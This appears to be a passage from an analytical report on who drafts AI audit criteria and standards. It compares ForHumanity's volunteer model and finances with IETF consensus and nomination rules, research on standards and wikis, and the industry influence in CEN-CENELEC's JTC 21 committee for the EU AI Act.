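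ForHumanity's membership has grown quickly by its own count. In comments on a draft US government framework for AI risk, ForHumanity reported more than 1,100 contributors, and the figure in the 2023 manual was more than 1,500. In an undated interview, apparently from 2024 or 2025, Carrier said ForHumanity had more than 2,200 members from 98 countries (AI Data & Analytics Network's *Interview with Ryan Carrier, The Executive Director and Founder of ForHumanity*). The total had passed 3,100 by January 2026 and 3,200 by July.

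These figures describe the pool from which ForHumanity draws, and joining takes little effort. The charity doesn't publish what share of the pool drafts. *Necessity Assessment Body of Knowledge & Template* (Leong and Chung, 2026), a guide, names two authors and three contributors, who together make up about 0.16% of the pool. One guide can't establish the overall share, and criteria may attract more people than guides do, but it suggests that the number of people who draft any one text could be very small.

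A core group of volunteers has clearly done a lot of work. Carrier said in the interview that a group had met every week since 28 April 2021 to go through the EU AI Act "word by word, line by line". The sessions began at two hours and grew to as long as three. Even at two hours, that is about 100 hours a year on one law. He also said ForHumanity had drafted more than 7,000 "risk controls, treatments and mitigations" across all its work. This total is a better measure of effort than of quality, since splitting one issue into five binary rules adds five to the count.

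Another group has met weekly since February 2023 to define the ways employers use AI, and had identified 62 of them, according to ForHumanity's *Projects*. In an obvious slip, the resulting January 2026 draft lists mentor matching, coaching tools and annual review scoring under disciplinary action, then lists them again with the same definitions under reviews and coaching. This could matter in an audit, because a company has to meet only the criteria for the categories of use it declares. Drafts are made public so that people can catch such errors, and volunteers may well have corrected this one since. But it got into a release from a body with over 3,100 contributors, so a large pool doesn't ensure that enough people read each page before publication.

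### Who pays, and who may use the result

The charity does all this on very little money, according to its 2024 tax return. Siviq, a website that republishes US charities' tax filings, carries the figures.

| Year | Gifts and grants | Programme income | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $1,300 | $0 | $1,300 |
| 2021 | $13,450 | $17,000 | $30,450 |
| 2022 | $13,002 | $23,041 | $36,043 |
| 2023 | $70,000 | $25,124 | $95,124 |
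| 2024 | $12,000 | $17,137 | $29,137 |

The five-year total of $192,054 is less than the $250,000 annual cost of one corporate delegate in the earlier invented example. In 2024 ForHumanity spent $63,369, more than twice its income, and its cash fell from $36,950 to $2,718, enough for about 16 days at that rate of spending. Carrier received $40,000 for an average of 60 hours a week, or roughly $13 an hour. The four other directors were unpaid and averaged four hours a week each. These figures cover only the US charity, and the French association may have its own money.

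Programme income presumably includes exam fees and licence fees, but the return doesn't separate them. When ForHumanity launched its courses in January 2022, it charged for the certification exams but not the introductory course. It planned to start charging for the combined curriculum later. By the time of Carrier's interview, more than 1,600 people had joined the training programme.

The charity relies mainly on licences to prevent free-riding. Volunteers donate their work, ForHumanity owns the text, and its Creative Commons licence lets anyone read and share the published documents but forbids commercial use and altered versions. A business that wants to earn money from the criteria needs one of four licences, which cover auditing and consulting, software, commercial teaching, and university use. It must also employ ForHumanity-certified auditors. Comparable licensees get identical terms,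 and even a large audit firm can't negotiate better ones. The licence fees help pay for maintaining the criteria.

An audit firm that contributes no volunteers therefore has to contribute at least some money. The amounts have been small. Licensees owe fees only once clients have paid them, and licences brought in at most $17,137 in 2024, the entire programme income for that year, to maintain criteria for laws in Europe, the United States, Brazil, India and elsewhere. The system could raise much more if governments made audits mandatory. At present, it still relies mostly on volunteers' unpaid work.

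Volunteers also give up much of their control over what they write. A volunteer who wrote a clause needs a licence to use it in her own consulting business. Because nobody may publish altered versions, contributors who think the criteria have gone wrong can't start a rival edition, as open-source programmers often do with code. This restriction also stops a developer from publishing a softened copy, but it leaves unhappy contributors with less leverage.

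### If a company enrolled fifty staff

There is no published evidence that anyone has tried to take over ForHumanity's drafting, so an attack on it can only be discussed as a hypothetical. ForHumanity's rulebooks can't show how many comments it has rejected, who employs the people on its weekly calls, or whether an executive director has ever excluded a member for pushing an employer's interests.

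If a developer told fifty employees to join, the published rules would let them all in. They could dominate the work, even though they would make up only 1.6% of the pool and contributors don't vote. If all fifty attended one two-hour call a week, they would put in 100 hours a week, compared with the 76 hours that Carrier and the four other directors together averaged in 2024. If the call normally attracted 20 people, the newcomers would outnumber the regulars by more than two to one.

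Public comments would help other members notice a campaign only if those members knew who worked for the developer. ForHumanity has a Slack channel where people "can share a bit" about themselves, but its published rules don't require them to name an employer. The executive director could still expel the whole group, perhaps for failure to yield. That would be quick, but it would depend on one overworked person's judgement, and the director could expel a group of honest critics just as easily.

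A company willing to wait would try to get its employees made Fellows. If it paid them to draft for two or three years, they could easily show more commitment than people who draft in the evenings. If enough of them became Fellows, the company could start electing directors. The Python Software Foundation introduced a partial safeguard in 2017, when it stopped electing its whole board at once. The four candidates with the most votes that June received three-year terms and the next four received two-year terms, so a group can no longer win every seat in a single election. ForHumanity says on its Fellows page that they elect directors "regularly" but doesn't say how long directors serve. Limiting the number of Fellows from any one employer would be a more direct defence.

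The company might not need fifty people, however. If it is being audited, it can appeal to the executive team to suspend a troublesome criterion. Reviewers must be free of conflicts, but two of the three things they consider are the audited company's risks and its auditor's. Publishing each appeal, with the reasons for the decision, would let contributors see whether appeals were weakening their work.

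### If a consultancy shaped the rules it sells advice on

ForHumanity expects consultants to make money from its criteria and sells them licences to do so. Many people who know enough to draft a good audit rule will also advise companies on AI compliance. Excluding them would deprive the charity of expertise that it can't afford to buy.

The supplier rule shows how hard it is to judge a consultant's motives from the text, because the wording would be the same whether the consultant proposed it for the money or to protect job applicants. An employer that uses AI components from three vendors can't certify its own system unless all three have certificates, so a consultancy gains three more potential clients and ForHumanity may earn more in licence fees. The hiring scheme also adds to demand, since a company can't get that certificate without satisfying one of the charity's general schemes.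 But there is a good reason for the supplier rule, because an employer's certificate would mean little if nobody had checked the vendor's software, which may make most of the decisions.

The separation between auditing and advising doesn't deal with this. It stops a firm from auditing its own work for a client, but the firm can still help write the rules and then advise every client on how to meet them. The manual is also inconsistent about how strict the separation is. Its list of roles bars a consultant from auditing its own client, without a time limit, while its licensing rules forbid the combination only within a 12-month period. Under the licensing rules, a firm could advise a company one year and audit it after the period ends.

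ForHumanity's best protections here are public comments and uniform licence terms. If a consultant proposes ten new documents when two would be enough, other contributors can object in the comments. The licence terms prevent the consultant from negotiating an exclusive right to sell the resulting advice. A public declaration of business interests would make objections more likely.

### If the core drafters left

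The finished text would survive, because ForHumanity owns it and has trained other people to use it. The charity records its courses, and its certified auditors promise to stay up to date with the law. Problems would start when a law changed or somebody found a mistake. The Fellows are responsible for keeping the criteria current, and *Projects* lists 11 schemes for privacy alone, for places including the EU, the UK, California, Brazil, India and Bermuda.

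ForHumanity already shows signs of a shortage of volunteers for supporting material. On an undated list from the charity, at least five planned entries in its guidance library, including examples of profiling and of human oversight, had a host "to be assigned" and work "not started yet". Auditors use this kind of guidance, which isn't binding, to judge whether a company's evidence is good enough, so missing entries could lead two auditors to different verdicts on the same rule. But the list may reflect ambition more than decline, since a group that plans many guides will have some without an author.

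Losing Carrier would probably hurt most. He was the only paid officer in 2024, and as executive director he answers every appeal against a criterion. If an auditor finds a serious flaw and the charity suspends the criterion, the flawed wording comes back into force after a year unless someone amends it or extends the suspension. Approval by a regulator would prevent a depleted group from making careless changes, but the regulator can't supply volunteers to do the drafting. The departing drafters couldn't publish an updated edition without ForHumanity's permission, so they would have to start again in their own words while auditors went on certifying companies against the old criteria.

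## Statistical studies of open standards and volunteer communities

ForHumanity's rulebooks can't show whether company employees get their way more often than other volunteers. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards, keeps public archives of its drafts and emails. Economists have used these archives to study what happens when an open process becomes commercially important, and other researchers have done similar work on wikis. None of these studies concerns audit criteria, so any conclusion about ForHumanity drawn from them is an inference.

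### How the IETF decides without voting

The IETF has participants but no members. Anyone can post a proposal, called an Internet Draft, to a public repository. Working groups debate the drafts by email and at three meetings a year, and a draft expires after six months unless its authors revise it. When a working group's chair finds enough agreement, the draft goes to the Internet Engineering Steering Group, a board of about twenty mostly long-standing participants. The board asks the whole IETF for comments before approving the draft. The IETF calls its published documents Requests for Comments, or RFCs.

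A chair looks for rough consensus. Resnick (2014), in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF*, gives one practical reason for not voting: without a membership list, nobody could say who has a vote. The chair instead considers each objection in turn. The group must have examined it and made an informed decision that it has been answered or isn't serious enough to stop the work. The objector doesn't have to be satisfied, but is owed a reasoned explanation and can appeal. At meetings, chairs sometimes ask people to hum for or against an option to find out where to start the discussion, not to settle it.

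Resnick illustrates the rule with a working group of more than 100 active participants who broadly support a new protocol. A few people object that the protocol will congest the network because it cannot slow down when traffic builds up. Nobody replies to them. The chair then asks for final comments, and 100 people write in to say the document is ready. The group still does not have rough consensus, because none of the 100 has dealt with the congestion problem.

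Resnick's second example applies the rule in the opposite direction. A group of half a dozen experts rejects one member's favourite algorithm for good reasons. The member then recruits 100 people, mostly colleagues and some of them from sales and marketing, to send emails supporting it. The chair asks each of them for new information and, if none replies, can declare rough consensus to reject the algorithm despite its 100 supporters.

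This would be a useful defence against the hypothetical developer that enrols fifty employees in ForHumanity, but ForHumanity's published process doesn't oblige anybody to answer an objection. Rough consensus also gives more weight to a brief contribution from an outsider because, according to Resnick, a group must address a substantive problem even if the person who raised it then leaves. A job applicant who spends one evening commenting on a draft would be entitled to an answer without attending later meetings.

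The defence is weaker against a developer that sends fifty capable engineers, each with a plausible argument. It also depends on chairs noticing when people have stopped objecting because they are exhausted. Resnick says that an objector who tells the group to do what it wants has capitulated, and that the objection still needs an answer, but a busy chair could easily mistake the capitulation for agreement.

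IETF practice also falls short of Resnick's account. Resnick wrote the account, which isn't binding, because chairs were increasingly treating hums as votes. An older IETF guideline described rough consensus as the "dominant view" of the group, which is closer to majority rule. The main statistical studies use drafts submitted before 2005, so they can't show how well Resnick's stricter version works.

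### Two seats per employer

A company seeking lasting influence would want a say in choosing the chairs, because so much depends on them. *What's in a (Missing) Name?* (Simcoe and Waguespack, 2009) explains that an IETF working group proposes its chair and a member of the steering group approves the choice. A nominating committee selects the steering group's members, and the IETF limits each employer's representation on that committee.

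Kucherawy, Hinden and Livingood's *IAB, IESG, IETF Trust, and IETF LLC Selection, Confirmation, and Recall Process* sets out the rules for the committee that nominates IETF leaders. Its ten voting members are drawn at random from a pool of eligible volunteers, by a method that outsiders can check. If two people from one organisation already have seats, the chair skips anyone else from it and takes the next name. The committee reviews about half of the steering group's positions each year, and a separate board must confirm its choices. People who sit on the IETF's leading bodies can't volunteer for the committee.

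Duke (2023), in *Nominating Committee Eligibility*, calculates how many volunteers it would take to capture the committee if the pool also held 300 legitimate ones. Without the limit of two seats per company, a single company would need 365 volunteers for an even chance of taking six of the ten seats. With the limit, at least three companies would have to conspire, and Duke calculates that they would need 771 volunteers between them. Applying the rule exactly as written, with surplus volunteers skipped and the next name drawn, lowers that figure to about 570. Either number would be hard to hide, and Duke describes a sudden surge of unfamiliar volunteers as an early warning.

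The process is vulnerable because volunteers declare their own affiliation and the IETF doesn't routinely check it. A company could also fund people who work elsewhere. Since 2023 the permanent rules have let people qualify by logging in to three of the last five meetings. This may be free, so one person could enrol under several names. The IETF publishes volunteers' names and affiliations partly so that others can spot false claims.

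ForHumanity could adopt a cap of two seats per employer more easily than a random draw, because the cap works in a group of any size, while a draw protects best when there are many honest volunteers. Neither measure guarantees that different selectors will choose different leaders. Baron, Ganglmair and colleagues studied women's representation among IETF leaders and concluded that including more women among those who select leaders is not enough unless the organisation's culture also changes. For similar reasons, adding job applicants or trade unionists to a selection committee might achieve less than hoped.

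### Commercial participation and slower decisions

Theory predicts that consensus takes longer when participants have more to gain from winning. The IETF is a good test because its work became valuable quite suddenly. The internet's main American network barred commercial traffic before 1991. In 1993 about half of IETF participants worked in the private sector, and by 2001 more than 80% did. This fits the prediction that companies join once a text is worth influencing, although many presumably came because they needed products that worked with the internet.

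Simcoe measured the effect on speed in *Standard Setting Committees* (2010), a draft of a paper that the American Economic Review published in 2012. The data covered 2,601 proposals submitted to 249 working groups between 1993 and 2003. For each group, Simcoe calculated the share of email domains on its mailing list that ended in .com or .net, and called this the "suit-to-beard" ratio.

Working groups with many company engineers might also face harder technical problems, so Simcoe used informational and experimental RFCs as a control. These documents go through the same review as standards, often in the same working groups, but the IETF doesn't endorse them as standards and companies have little reason to fight over them. As company participation rises, hard problems or slow chairs should delay both kinds of document, while commercial conflict should delay standards more than the controls.

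The gap did widen, and in the main estimate each extra percentage point of company participation added 7.8 days to the time a standard took, relative to the controls. Company participation in working groups rose by about 30 points during the 1990s, which implies an extra 234 days, or nearly eight months. The average standard took 774 days. The estimate fell to 5.4 days when Simcoe compared only documents from the same working group, and rose to 12.3 when he allowed for authors moving controversial proposals off the standards track. For a 30-point rise, these two estimates imply delays of a little over five months and about a year.

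The effect was largest in the technical areas closest to commercial products, as one would expect if commercial interests were causing it. A second measure of commercial interest, based on the patents held by companies with proposals before each group, had no clear effect on the gap. The main comparisons also leave out about 40% of the proposals, because the IETF never published them.

However, a delay doesn't prove capture, because a standard may take longer when companies are blocking an improvement or when other participants are stopping them from getting what they want. An earlier draft of the study from 2008 linked longer delays to more citations afterwards. The extra time may have produced better standards, or important standards may attract both arguments and citations. To find capture, researchers would have to read what changed in the text, whereas Simcoe's data recorded dates and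 email addresses.

A smaller result is probably more relevant to unpaid drafters. Standards with an academic or non-profit author took roughly three to six months longer than those with only commercial authors, again relative to the controls. Simcoe attributes this to outsiders having less to trade. A company can give way on one standard in return for support on another, or offer cheap access to its patents, while an academic usually works on one or two standards and has nothing comparable to offer. Volunteers writing AI audit criteria would be in much the same position. The evidence is weaker than for the main result, because the difference was no longer statistically significant when Simcoe compared documents within working groups.

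Simcoe and Resnick disagree about whether this sort of trading is desirable. In Simcoe's model, concessions help a committee reach agreement sooner. Resnick argues that when two people drop their objections to each other's proposals, the group ends up with two unsolved problems. Both could be right, in which case a drafting body that measures its success by how quickly it publishes criteria will tend to reward bargains that weaken those criteria.

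Companies at the IETF also generally needed some standard, because a product that can't communicate with others is hard to sell. A developer awaiting its first audit may prefer to have no standard, so the effect on audit criteria could be larger.

It could also be smaller, because dissatisfied AI developers can turn to other standards bodies or write their own frameworks. IETF participants had fewer alternatives. Simcoe points out that the IETF had very few competitors in internet standards. Its steering group also vets new working groups, partly to stop people from shopping around inside the IETF.

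The comparison of 59 standards bodies by Chiao, Lerner and Tirole supports the theory of forum shopping, but it covered the bodies' rules and didn't follow companies that took a proposal to another body after losing an argument at the first. Even so, fast and friendly agreement may be a bad sign in a volunteer body with many rivals, because the companies with the most to lose may have stopped attending.

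### Whose proposals get read

A proposal can also fail because hardly anyone reads it. In the early 2000s the IETF received about 80 new or revised documents a week, averaging 23 pages each, which was more than anyone could read. Simcoe and Waguespack found an unusually good way to test whether a well-known name helped a proposal.

The IETF announced every new draft by email. When clerical staff were busy, typically just before a meeting, they sometimes replaced some authors' names with "et al." This created a natural experiment, because the staff hid names to save time and not because of anything about the authors. Anyone who opened the draft could still see all the names on its front page.

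Simcoe and Waguespack examined drafts with two to five authors submitted between 2000 and 2003. They treated an author who had ever chaired a working group as having high status. Drafts from the rush before a meeting might do worse for other reasons, such as careless writing, so they also measured what happened when "et al." hid only less prominent authors. Their simplest model implies roughly these chances of publication for the 3,719 drafts that people submitted on their own initiative:

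| | No chair among the authors | Chair among the authors | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All names in the announcement | 5.5% | 15.5% | 10 points |
| Names hidden, including any chair's | 0.5% | 3.9% | 3.4 points |

Hiding the names removed about two-thirds of the chairs' advantage. The abstract of the published version, *Status, Quality, and Attention*, puts the figure as high as three-quarters. Drafts with a visible chair also came up on more mailing lists, which suggests that the name attracted readers early. These effects are large for a line in an email, but they rest on only 127 drafts in which "et al." hid a chair's name. When the researchers added the authors' past publications to the model, hiding a chair's name no longer had a separate effect. Hiding the name of an author with a strong publication record still did, so readers may have been responding to experience rather than rank.

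Simcoe and Waguespack tested whether the IETF had been too lenient with chairs. If it had, chairs' published documents should have attracted fewer citations than other people's. Patents cited both about equally often, and the results for citations in academic articles were inconclusive. They tentatively concluded that an author's name was a useful guide to quality, which would make it a fairly sensible way to choose what to read.

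Reputation can be exploited even if it is a useful guide. A developer that wants its wording adopted could employ a few well-known drafters instead of fifty unknown ones, and nothing in the process would look unusual. ForHumanity might be vulnerable to this, since its Fellows manage the review of criteria and presumably know one another. This is an inference, because nobody has run a similar test on ForHumanity's comments.

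Hiding names would also hide who works for an audited company, which contributors need to know. A drafting body could show each proposer's employer but withhold the name until the first round of comments closes.

A better remedy may be to have someone read every submission. Simcoe and Waguespack also studied 1,326 drafts that working groups had adopted, often after asking for them. The IETF published 47% of these, compared with 7% of the drafts people submitted on their own. Hiding a chair's name had no detectable effect on the adopted drafts, most likely because the working group would read them anyway.

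### Gatekeepers and newcomers

The same shortage of attention forces open communities to turn work away, and they can choose badly. Ganglmair and Simcoe estimate that 60% of IETF proposals contain a publishable idea but that only a third of those ideas survive review. The estimate depends on a model of how quickly authors learn whether an idea is good, so it is rougher than a count. But it suggests that an open process can still lose most of the useful work it receives.

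*Laboratories of Oligarchy?* (Shaw and Hill, 2014) tested an old claim in political sociology that even democratic organisations end up under the control of a few leaders. Shaw and Hill followed hundreds of wikis as they grew and found that the early leaders became entrenched, and that growth tended to strengthen their position. The study shows who held power but not whether the pages got worse, and a founder may well be the best editor a wiki has. For ForHumanity, the finding is a reason not to assume that a membership of more than 3,200 will spread authority by itself.

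*The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (Halfaker et al., 2013) studied Wikipedia after its period of fastest growth. Experienced editors had written rules and built semi-automated tools to deal with a large volume of vandalism and poor edits. The tools worked, but they also led editors to reject the work of well-meaning newcomers, who were then less likely to stay, and the number of active editors fell. Nobody intended to shrink the community, and each rejection may have looked reasonable to the editor who made it.

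Greenstein and Zhu compared the political slant of Wikipedia and *Encyclopaedia Britannica* by counting phrases that Democratic or Republican politicians favour in pairs of articles on the same American topics. Wikipedia's articles were more slanted on average, though the difference shrank in articles that people had revised many times. Open contribution therefore did not produce neutrality by default, which complicates the case for drafting bodies to accept more contributions and reject fewer.

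The wiki studies therefore give reasons both for and against strict gatekeeping. It protects the text today but drives away some of the people who would have corrected it later, and many revisions can reduce bias only if enough people stay to make them. The revisers probably also have to disagree with each other. Articles on American politics attract editors from both parties, but a clause about the records that an AI vendor must keep might attract fifty revisions from compliance consultants and none from anybody the system affects. In that case, a long revision history would be weak evidence that the clause is unbiased.

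Standards work also involves far fewer people. The data set in Perkins (2024) covers 8,711 RFCs by 6,200 authors and metadata on 38,400 people. If all the authors are among those people, about one in six has written an RFC. The work goes beyond authorship, since the data set also includes 2.5 million emails and 6,759 reports of errors in published RFCs. ForHumanity lists about a twelfth as many people as the data set does, and by its founder's count it has drafted more than 7,000 controls and similar items. Unless its contributors are unusually active, most clauses can't have received nearly as much scrutiny as a popular Wikipedia article.

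ForHumanity could answer part of this question by publishing how many people commented on each clause. It could also try to avoid repeating Wikipedia's experience by having someone explain to newcomers why each suggestion was rejected and propose a better version, though its core volunteers may not have the time.

### A weak audit rule still appears to work

The greatest difficulty in applying these findings to AI audits is that internet standards are tested by whether products work together, and audit criteria have no such test. An old IETF motto pairs rough consensus with "running code". If two companies' products are built from the same standard but can't exchange data, their engineers find out quickly and have a strong reason to fix the problem. Simcoe calls compatibility standards self-enforcing, because a company that ignores them ends up with products that don't work with anyone else's.

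If volunteers instead replace the strict hiring criterion with the loose one, the audit still runs smoothly. The employer gets its certificate and the auditor gets paid, so everyone who deals directly with the criteria has reason to think they work. The women who applied don't know that the rule changed.

If criteria are too strict, an employer that fails unfairly will complain, and under ForHumanity's rules it can appeal to the executive team, but an employer has no reason to report that it passed unfairly. This imbalance could make criteria drift towards leniency even if all the drafters are honest and err equally often in both directions.

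For example, a new set of criteria might contain ten errors that make it too strict and ten that make it too loose. Suppose that each year the drafters correct half of the remaining strict errors because companies complain about them, and a tenth of the remaining loose ones because researchers and journalists expose them. After three years, about one strict error and seven loose ones would remain, even though every correction was justified and nobody had captured the process.

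Rough consensus is also harder to apply without a technical test. Resnick tells chairs to separate choices that some people dislike from choices that won't work. Engineers can simulate a network to test whether a protocol will congest it, but no simulation can determine whether a group's shortlisting rate must be 70% or 80% of the best group's to be fair, because the answer depends partly on how much protection applicants deserve. If fifty employees of a developer argue for 70% and give reasons, a chair can't dismiss them as easily as they could dismiss a sales department that has nothing to say about an algorithm.

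Some flaws in network standards are just as hard to notice as flaws in audit criteria. Two programs can exchange messages perfectly over a connection that a third party can read, which is one reason the IETF has had long disputes over wiretapping and encryption. Its work on those subjects is probably a better guide to AI audit criteria than its rules for moving data. The statistical studies don't separate the two kinds of work, so their averages mostly describe work on which engineers could check one another.

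The findings about how people behave should transfer to the drafting of AI audit criteria better than those about quality. Readers short of time will favour familiar names whatever the subject, and companies will send more staff when a text affects their products. There is less reason to expect a volunteer body for AI audits to match the IETF's technical record, because much of that record may be due to the running code.

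Drafters can create some of the missing feedback themselves. Before adopting the hiring rule, they could apply it to a test system that shortlists women at 70% of the men's rate. If they had already agreed that such a system should fail and the draft rule passed it, they would know the rule needed fixing. This method would test the rule only against faults the drafters thought to include, and a company that wanted a loose rule would have a reason to influence that choice too.

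## Who drafts Europe's AI rules: counts, interviews and an official inquiry

JTC 21, the European committee that writes standards for the EU AI Act, offers more direct evidence than internet standards or wikis. It drafts criteria for AI systems, large companies follow its work closely, and campaigners, officials and its own members have all tried to find out who does the drafting. However, people join through national standards bodies, which charge membership fees, and national delegations vote on the results, so JTC 21 is a comparison for ForHumanity rather than an example of open volunteer drafting.

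### How a clause becomes a European standard

The AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, including software that employers use to select staff, but leaves much of the detail open. For instance, it requires the risk remaining after a developer's precautions to be "acceptable". In May 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write standards supplying the detail, and it amended the request in 2025.

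Harmonised standards are voluntary, but once the Commission has cited one in the EU's Official Journal, a system built to it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers, as the Commission noted in the amended request. Most providers of high-risk systems will assess their own compliance, according to *Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act*, a policy paper from the Weizenbaum Institute, a German research centre. Companies will therefore often apply the standards' criteria to their own systems.

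An expert who wants the standard on bias to include the strict hiring rule from the earlier example, with its 80% threshold, would propose it in one of JTC 21's five working groups, which draft by consensus. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in its January 2025 investigation *Bias baked in* that experts in the working groups represent only themselves and their companies. Delegations from national standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN, make the strategic decisions and vote. Each delegation has to follow the position of a "mirror committee" at home, so the rule would need support in those committees too.

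The draft would then go to public enquiry, when anyone can comment through a national body. The members of CEN and CENELEC would hold a formal vote and ratify the text before the European Commission decided whether to cite it. The Commission told the EU's Ombudsman that it could refuse a standard that fell short of the law but had no power to interfere in the technical drafting. Seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as non-voting observers. A member state or the European Parliament can still object to a standard after it is cited.

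Opponents of the rule can try to remove it at each stage, and it is easiest to remove early. In a working group, a vendor's engineer may have to persuade only the few people writing that clause. A job applicant who hasn't joined a national body will first see the draft at the public enquiry, by which time the drafters may have spent years on it and be reluctant to start again.

### Counting a committee with no public list

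CEN and CENELEC don't publish JTC 21's membership, so the Observatory searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee. It added people whose colleagues clearly described them as involved in posts, and a few it found through conference profiles and similar pages. Of the 143 people it identified, 54 came from companies, 24 from consultancies, 23 from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society. The other 29 had other roles.

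The Observatory's main finding is that corporations and consultancies supply more than half of the 143 members. This majority depends on the consultancies, since corporations alone supply 38% and the two groups together supply 55%. The Observatory had a reason to include consultancies, because consultants don't have to declare publicly whose interests they represent. But consultants can gain from long and demanding criteria that most developers would oppose, and a combined total hides that difference.

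The list is also incomplete. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) put the membership at more than 200. If there were exactly 200 members, 57 would be missing from the list. The share from companies and consultancies would fall to 39% if none of those 57 worked for one, and rise to 68% if all of them did.

The Observatory saw no reason to think that some kinds of member were more likely than others to mention JTC 21 online. That seems optimistic, because consultants, unlike civil servants, advertise their expertise to win clients. The Observatory also couldn't confirm everyone's membership, although several insiders told it the list looked accurate.

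A few national bodies publish who sits on their AI committees. These lists are firmer evidence because they don't rely on LinkedIn, and they relate more directly to the formal vote. The table shows how the Observatory classified the members.

| Committee | People listed | Industry | Academics and researchers | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTC 21 (LinkedIn search) | 143 | 38%, or 55% with consultancies | 16%, including think tanks | 9% |
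| France | not given | more than half | 18% | 4% |
| United Kingdom | 89 | more than half | about 20% | 2% |
| Netherlands | 52 | 58% | not given | not given |

The British committee had two members from civil society, and the Dutch one had more branches of the electronics company Philips than civil society organisations. Olson's theory predicts this pattern, but the committees may also look like this because companies employ most of the people who understand the subject, and the counts aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

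### A questionnaire with the opposite result

JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness launched a questionnaire in March 2025. According to the Commission's reply to the Ombudsman, the results showed that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. Two months earlier, the Commission had told the Observatory that industry "still represents the majority of participants". CEN and CENELEC keep the questionnaire results on a platform that requires a login, so the public can't see the exact shares or how many people answered.

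Both results could be accurate, partly because some consultants may count themselves as "independents". In the Observatory's sample, 65 of the 143 people worked for neither a company nor a consultancy. If each of them fitted one of the questionnaire's non-industry categories, and seven of the 24 consultants described themselves as independent, the non-industry group would total 72, just over half. A self-employed consultant could truthfully choose that description while earning most of her income from one large developer.

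Small Business Standards is also hard to classify. EU law gives it the same status as consumer and labour groups, but it represents businesses, some of which will have to meet the criteria.

The respondents could also be unrepresentative of the committee. In a committee of 200, for example, 110 members might come from companies and consultancies and 90 from elsewhere. If 30% of the first group and 50% of the second responded, industry would make up 55% of the committee but only 42% of the answers (33 of 78). People who worry about inclusiveness are probably more willing to fill in a form about it, and a trade union representative chairs the task group that sent this one. Some members may also have joined or left between the two counts.

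Either side can currently cite a majority. A public register of each member's employer and each consultant's main clients would settle most of the dispute.

### What a headcount misses

Even a complete register wouldn't show who writes the standards. An officer on one national AI committee told the Observatory that about twenty people keep track of the standards in practice, and that at most five write them. A committee of 200 could therefore have a balanced membership while one company's staff wrote most of the text.

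Drafting roles also matter, and they don't all favour large companies. Small Business Standards convenes the working group responsible for some of the most important standards for the Act, those on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The consumer group ANEC has experts in every working group. But Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations, including Ireland's. Heads of delegation must present their country's agreed position, but they choose how hard to push it. One JTC 21 expert said, "You can abstain in a way that gets everyone else to object."

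A headcount also counts employees of the same company separately. A company with offices in several countries can join each country's standards body and send people through each one. One experienced participant described seeing people from seven countries raise their hands and voice very similar opinions, before realising that "they all have the same line manager". Camille Dornier, who had followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, had also seen experts from different countries defend a comment from their shared employer. Other sources suggested that large companies pay consultants to speak for them in countries where they have no office.

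This tactic works because speakers at JTC 21 meetings give only their name and country, so seven colleagues can look like agreement across Europe. CEN and CENELEC's code of conduct makes the tactic harder to expose by restricting what participants can reveal about each other's identities and employers. Deciding by rough consensus would give the seven little more weight than one person. JTC 21 could also copy the Internet Engineering Task Force's limit on seats per employer, but it would have to record employers first.

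Large companies' resources give them a less visible advantage. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for a long time, said drafting often starts with an empty page and an open call for contributions. A company that already has an internal policy can submit it and make it the starting point for everyone else. The policy may be good, but other members then have to argue for each change, and if they fail, the company will find the standard easy to meet. An expert from a non-profit waited nine months for access to the documents. Experts usually pay their own travel and hotel costs.

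The interviews have obvious limits. The Observatory opposes corporate lobbying and spoke to just over ten people. Many were anonymous, which is understandable given the confidentiality rules, but it means nobody can check their accounts. Most of the named critics work for unions, consumer groups or civil liberties organisations. The chair of JTC 21, Sebastian Hallensleben, is a useful exception because he had little reason to make his own committee look bad. He agreed that large corporations typically have more resources than non-profits, "even when the latter mobilise everything they can".

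The accounts are good evidence that companies have used these tactics at least occasionally, but not of how often. Nobody in the report connects the seven raised hands to a particular clause that became weaker.

### The fight over a ready-made standard

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI work. An expert who sat on both the international committee and JTC 21 said that large US technology companies pushed hard for Europe to adopt it as the quality management standard under the AI Act. Marta Janczarski of Microsoft had edited the international standard and was also JTC 21's editor for the European one.

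Critics objected that the standard deals with an organisation and its processes, while the Act regulates products. They also objected that the Act covers risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, whereas the Commission understood the ISO standard to mean risks to the organisation. The expert who served on both committees said the international definition of risk would have let companies balance profit against human rights. Under it, the vendor of a hiring tool might weigh the chance that the tool wrongly rejects women against the revenue lost by delaying its launch.

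The push to adopt the international text wholesale failed. JTC 21 agreed to go through the subject line by line, following that text where it fitted and departing from it elsewhere, but the argument delayed the start of that work by more than a year. The Commission also ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for the Act's quality management requirement.

This comes closer to evidence of capture than any count of seats, because it involves a specific text, identifiable supporters and a likely loss of protection. It also shows that a committee with many company experts can refuse what some of the largest companies want, at least when the Commission is watching. The push does not prove bad faith, since a company that sells in fifty countries has a legitimate reason to prefer one standard to two.

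Companies may have more success where the difference between the texts is less obvious. CEN and CENELEC's progress chart showed that more than a third of the standards under development in JTC 21 had a high or very high similarity to international ones. Company representatives had edited six of the seven international standards for which the chart named an editor. Companies take part in both committees, but the civil society groups with a guaranteed place at JTC 21 have no automatic right to attend the international one, so some arguments may be settled before those groups can take part.

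### Paying for people to attend

The Commission defends industry's central role mainly on the grounds that technical standards need technical expertise. It considers the role reasonable because companies know how AI systems work and will be the main users of the standards. The Commission also funds some of the groups that oppose industry. Four organisations have a legal right to EU support for their work on standards, and the Commission's reply to the Ombudsman gives these average annual amounts.

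| Organisation | Represents | EU funding |
|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards | Small and medium-sized firms | €1.65 million |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million |
| ECOS | Environmental groups | €833,000 |
| European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) | Workers | €366,000 |

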